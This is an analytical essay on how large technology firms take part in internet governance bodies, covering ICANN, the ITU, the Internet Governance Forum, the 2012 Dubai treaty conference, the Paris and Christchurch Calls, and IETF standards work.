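The US Department of Commerce created ICANN in 1998 to manage domain names, internet addresses and the root servers, the top level of the internet's address book, according to *Information Societies and Digital Divides* (2008). Of the four bodies, ICANN gives companies the most formal power. The council that develops its policy on domain endings such as .com reserves seats for companies that run those endings, companies that sell names and other commercial users, alongside noncommercial groups. ICANN's board makes the final decisions, and a committee of governments advises it.

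When ICANN invited applications for new domain endings in 2012, Google applied for 101 and Amazon for 76. At $185,000 per application, Google paid about $18.7 million and Amazon about $14.1 million. The fees bought a chance to run part of the domain name system, so they are better evidence of a business investment than of a wish to write the rules.

Governments have a limited role at ICANN, and Amazon's application for .amazon would probably have failed at a body where they vote. Brazil and Peru, which share the Amazon basin, objected, and the governments' committee advised ICANN to refuse. The board did so in 2014. An independent panel later faulted that decision, and in 2019 the board let the application go ahead over the two countries' objections.

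Some governments had long wanted more power over ICANN. At the Internet Governance Forum's 2007 meeting in Rio de Janeiro, Brazil's representatives proposed limiting ICANN to coordination, according to *Information Society* (2012). One speaker said the role of governments was among ICANN's most important features, while another thought the arrangement was unstable.

### Paying to sit at the ITU

A company that joins the ITU's standards sector may submit proposals to every study group and chair meetings. According to an older ITU leaflet, it also shares final approval of standards with governments. Membership costs 31,800 Swiss francs a year in the standards sector, the same in the radio sector and 7,950 in the development sector. An associate pays 10,600 francs to join one study group in standards or radio.

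Amazon is on the ITU's list of *Platinum Sector Members*, which are firms that belong to all three sectors or pay the equivalent, 71,550 francs a year at list prices. Apple and Google are on the list of *Gold Sector Members*, which covers two sectors or the equivalent. These sums are trivial for such firms, so the fees show that they want to be present but little about how much they value the ITU.

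Firms have practical reasons to attend the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), which coordinates the use of the radio frequencies that Apple's phones and Amazon's broadband satellites depend on. No rival body does this, so a firm that needs spectrum has no alternative.

A firm also needs its government's approval to join the ITU. The ITU sends each application to the national administration of the country where the firm is based, according to ITU's *Your Gateway to Shaping the Future of Global Radio Spectrum Management*. This approval is the clearest formal power a home government has over participation in any of the four bodies. The US government has evidently not used it to keep the largest American firms out.

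### A forum that decides nothing

The Internet Governance Forum began as a compromise. Brazil, China, South Africa and some Arab states objected that ICANN worked under a contract with the US government, but the American delegation refused to discuss giving up control of the master list of domain endings. At a UN summit in Tunis in 2005, governments agreed to hold a wider debate instead, as *Impact of Internet Governance* (2013) recounts. The Forum first met in Athens in 2006. It brings governments, companies, engineers and campaigners together on an equal footing, but cannot make decisions.

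Firms have put some effort into the Internet Governance Forum, even though it makes no rules. Google and Microsoft have donated to its trust fund, and in 2022 the UN Secretary-General chose Vint Cerf, a Google executive who co-designed the internet's core protocols, to chair its Leadership Panel. Firms may benefit indirectly, because giving governments a place to air their complaints makes it easier to leave decisions with ICANN and the IETF, where companies have more say.

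The Forum's mandate was temporary until the UN reviewed its internet policies in 2025. The UN General Assembly's *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly* made the Forum permanent, with a secretariat inside the UN. The General Assembly also asked the Forum to report its outcomes to other UN bodies and asked the Secretary-General to propose stable funding. It did not give the Forum power to make rules.

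Governments adopted the WSIS+20 text by consensus on 17 December 2025, according to ITU's *WSIS+20 Review*. India thought it was not ambitious enough, but nobody asked for a vote, according to a commentary in CircleID, an internet industry publication. The Internet Society, a nonprofit that supports the IETF, called the decision a "significant victory" in *WSIS+20 Reaffirms Multistakeholder Governance and a Lasting IGF*. The result suits companies that like the existing division of work, but it is not evidence that they brought it about, because companies had no vote and many governments and nonprofits wanted the same thing.

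### The Dubai conference of 2012

In December 2012 the ITU's member states met in Dubai to revise a binding telecommunications treaty from 1988. Some governments wanted to extend it to the internet. The conference is a good test of agenda control because governments were deciding whether a body in which companies had no vote should gain power over their business.

Google campaigned in public, launching a "Take Action" page in November. On it, Google wrote that "Only governments have a voice at the ITU" (CircleID, 2012), that engineers and companies had no vote, and that the treaty proposals were confidential. Microsoft also warned that the talks could lead to tighter regulation, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google Launches #Freeandopen Campaign To Defend The Internet* (2012). More than 1,000 organisations from over 160 countries joined the campaign, by Google's count in *Keep the Internet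 free and open* (2012).

Google's description of the ITU was partly wrong. Companies had no vote on the treaty, but those that paid to join could contribute to the ITU's standards work. The American delegation to Dubai also included people from industry. In a reply published by Global Voices, the ITU denied that the process was secretive, saying governments could share the documents with anyone. It also said the conference would leave domain names and internet addresses alone and deal with matters such as roaming charges, taxes, spam and cybercrime.

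European telecoms operators proposed treaty language that would have helped them charge companies like Google for the traffic they send. The trade publication eWeek pointed out that tighter rules could directly affect Google's operations and revenue. The telecoms companies had worked through the ITU for decades, while the internet companies were used to the IETF and ICANN. Each industry wanted to settle the question in the bodies where it was already strong, as the theory of venue choice predicts.

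By the end, 89 countries had signed the treaty, and 55 had refused or asked for more time. Google (2012) wrote, "We stand with the countries who refused to sign." The final text did not cover domain names, but it had clauses on spam and network security, and an attached non-binding resolution gave the ITU a role in internet policy. The countries that did not sign remained bound by the 1988 version.

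Google's campaign fits agenda control, since the company acted before the text was settled and objected to who would decide as much as to any proposed rule. But the evidence can't separate Google's influence from its government's position. The United States refused to sign, and both houses of Congress had unanimously passed resolutions against UN control of the internet. American firms were urging their government toward a position it already held. The campaign may have had more effect in other countries, though nobody seems to have measured it.

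Google, Apple and Amazon now pay to belong to the ITU, so Google's objection in 2012 was evidently not to the organisation as a whole. A firm can work in a body's technical groups while trying to stop that body from taking on new subjects. AI companies have acted similarly at the UN, where their staff sit on the scientific panel and business groups welcomed the fact that the Global Dialogue would not negotiate binding texts.

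### The Paris Call and the Christchurch Call

French President Emmanuel Macron launched the Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace on 12 November 2018. Its nine principles include protecting elections and critical infrastructure from cyberattacks and stopping companies from "hacking back" at their attackers. Microsoft's *An important step toward peace and security in the digital world* (2018) counted 370 signatories, 51 of them governments. Fortune (2018) reported that China and Russia did not sign. The United States also stayed out at first.

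The Christchurch Call followed a terrorist attack on two mosques in New Zealand on 15 March 2019. The gunman killed 51 people and broadcast the attack live on Facebook. Two months later, Macron and New Zealand's prime minister, Jacinda Ardern, asked governments and platforms to act against such material. According to New Zealand's foreign ministry, companies agreed to develop tools that stop people uploading it, to be more open about what they remove, and to review how their algorithms direct users.

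| Participant | Paris Call | Christchurch Call |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | November 2018 | May 2019 |
| Google | November 2018 | May 2019 |
| Facebook (now Meta) | November 2018 | May 2019 |
| Amazon | No | May 2019 |
| Twitter (now X) | No | May 2019 |
| Apple | No | Not at launch |
| OpenAI | No | November 2023 |
| Anthropic | No | November 2023 |
| US government | November 2021 | May 2021 |

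American firms signed two texts in the table that their own government had declined to endorse, which did not happen with any of the AI pledges. In May 2019 the White House said it was "not currently in a position to join the endorsement" of the Christchurch Call, as Asian Lite reported. Amazon, Facebook, Google, Microsoft and Twitter endorsed it anyway, according to the New Zealand Law Society's *Christchurch Call adopted by many nations*. Several of the same firms signed the Paris Call three years before the US government did. This is fairly strong evidence that American companies don't simply follow their government, although the White House supported the Christchurch Call's general aims and threatened no one for signing.

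The number of Paris Call signatories overstates how many firms decided independently to sign. The French foreign ministry's *Liste des soutiens à l'Appel de Paris* (2018), dated 28 November, lists 70 companies, including Facebook, Cisco, Oracle and Salesforce, under the Cybersecurity Tech Accord, an industry pact that Microsoft had organised that April. It also lists 16 names, including IBM, under the Charter of Trust, a similar pact led by Siemens. Cisco and Dell belong to both pacts. Google, Intel and Samsung signed separately. Companies already in one of these pacts needed little persuading to support the Paris Call, which had much the same aims.

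Microsoft had campaigned since 2017 for governments to agree limits on cyberattacks, and the Paris Call's commitments are at least as demanding for states as for companies. Signing was a way for Microsoft to promote its own proposal. *The supporters*, a later Paris Call list, includes Huawei, which was not on the 2018 list. Huawei's government never joined, which is further evidence against home-government pressure as the reason firms signed. By 2021 the Paris Call had the support of 706 companies and other private bodies, and 81 states, according to its *For trust and security in cyberspace*.

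Amazon and Apple are still not on the Paris Call's list, and neither company seems to have explained why. They also stayed out of Macron's "Tech for Good" pledge of November 2020, in which 75 technology executives accepted principles that included paying a fair share of tax, according to The Star's *Amazon, Apple stay away from new French initiative to set principles* (2020). Apple declined to comment, but French officials said they were still talking to the company, according to NDTV.

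The liability explanation doesn't fit Amazon's choices well, because Amazon accepted the more specific Christchurch text but not the general Paris one. Amazon was probably more concerned about its live-streaming site, Twitch, which another attacker could use as the Christchurch gunman had used Facebook. Reputation is the simplest explanation for Facebook, which had removed 1.5 million copies of the attack video within a day and faced worldwide criticism.

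Zoom and the games platform Roblox joined the Christchurch Call later, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Discord and Vimeo followed in November 2023 (Witton 2023, *Dame Jacinda Ardern's Christchurch Call grows*). By then the Call's leaders were discussing the misuse of generative AI, which made it relevant to AI developers. But the Paris Call's subject, cyberattacks, was just as relevant to them, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is on its list of supporters. One possible reason for the difference is that the Christchurch Call was still actively recruiting companies.

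Google and Meta sent nobody to the same November 2023 meeting in Paris, and Macron told the BBC that "they don't want to play anymore". Neither company had withdrawn its support, so a list of signatories would not have shown that their participation had changed. Signing in 2019, while the attack was still in the news, had brought more public credit than a meeting four years later could. The companies also had an alternative in the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, which Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube had founded in 2017 and which did much of the technical work. It is unclear which reason mattered more.

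### Influence or engineering

Agenda control explains the Dubai campaign well but the IETF only partly. A firm that wanted influence for its own sake would keep its people in every important drafting group. Microsoft is one of the most active companies in UNESCO's AI work and on the European AI standards committee, yet its share of IETF authors fell by more than three quarters from its peak. Companies' products better explain their shares of IETF authors. Cisco and Huawei sell the equipment that runs the IETF's protocols, so their engineers have to work on those protocols anyway. Authorship is an imperfect measure of influence, though, because one well-placed engineer can shape a standard that thousands of companies use.

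Google's work on QUIC, a method of sending web traffic faster, fits both explanations. Google deployed QUIC before taking it to the IETF, which published the standard in May 2021 after five years of work. Welzl, Oepen and colleagues, in *Collaboration in the IETF*, call this approach "shoot first, discuss later" and ask whether large companies now use the IETF to approve what they have already built. Google could deploy QUIC first because it controlled both a popular browser and the servers behind its own websites.

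Google could have kept control of QUIC by keeping the protocol to itself, but it needed other companies' browsers and servers to support it, and their engineers worked through the IETF. Starting with a working product let Google set the agenda there, but the working group still changed the design, replacing Google's own encryption method with the standard one.

AI developers now have a similar need. OpenAI and Anthropic are largely absent from formal AI standards committees, but in December 2025 they and the payments company Block founded the Agentic AI Foundation, which oversees protocols that connect AI agents to other software. *From TCP/IP to MCP* treats it as the counterpart of the IETF for agents. Unlike a chatbot, an agent is of little use if it can't connect to other companies' tools, so the engineering explanation fits both their absence from the committees and the foundation. A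 desire for influence could also explain why they founded it, since Anthropic wrote the foundation's best-known protocol before handing it over.
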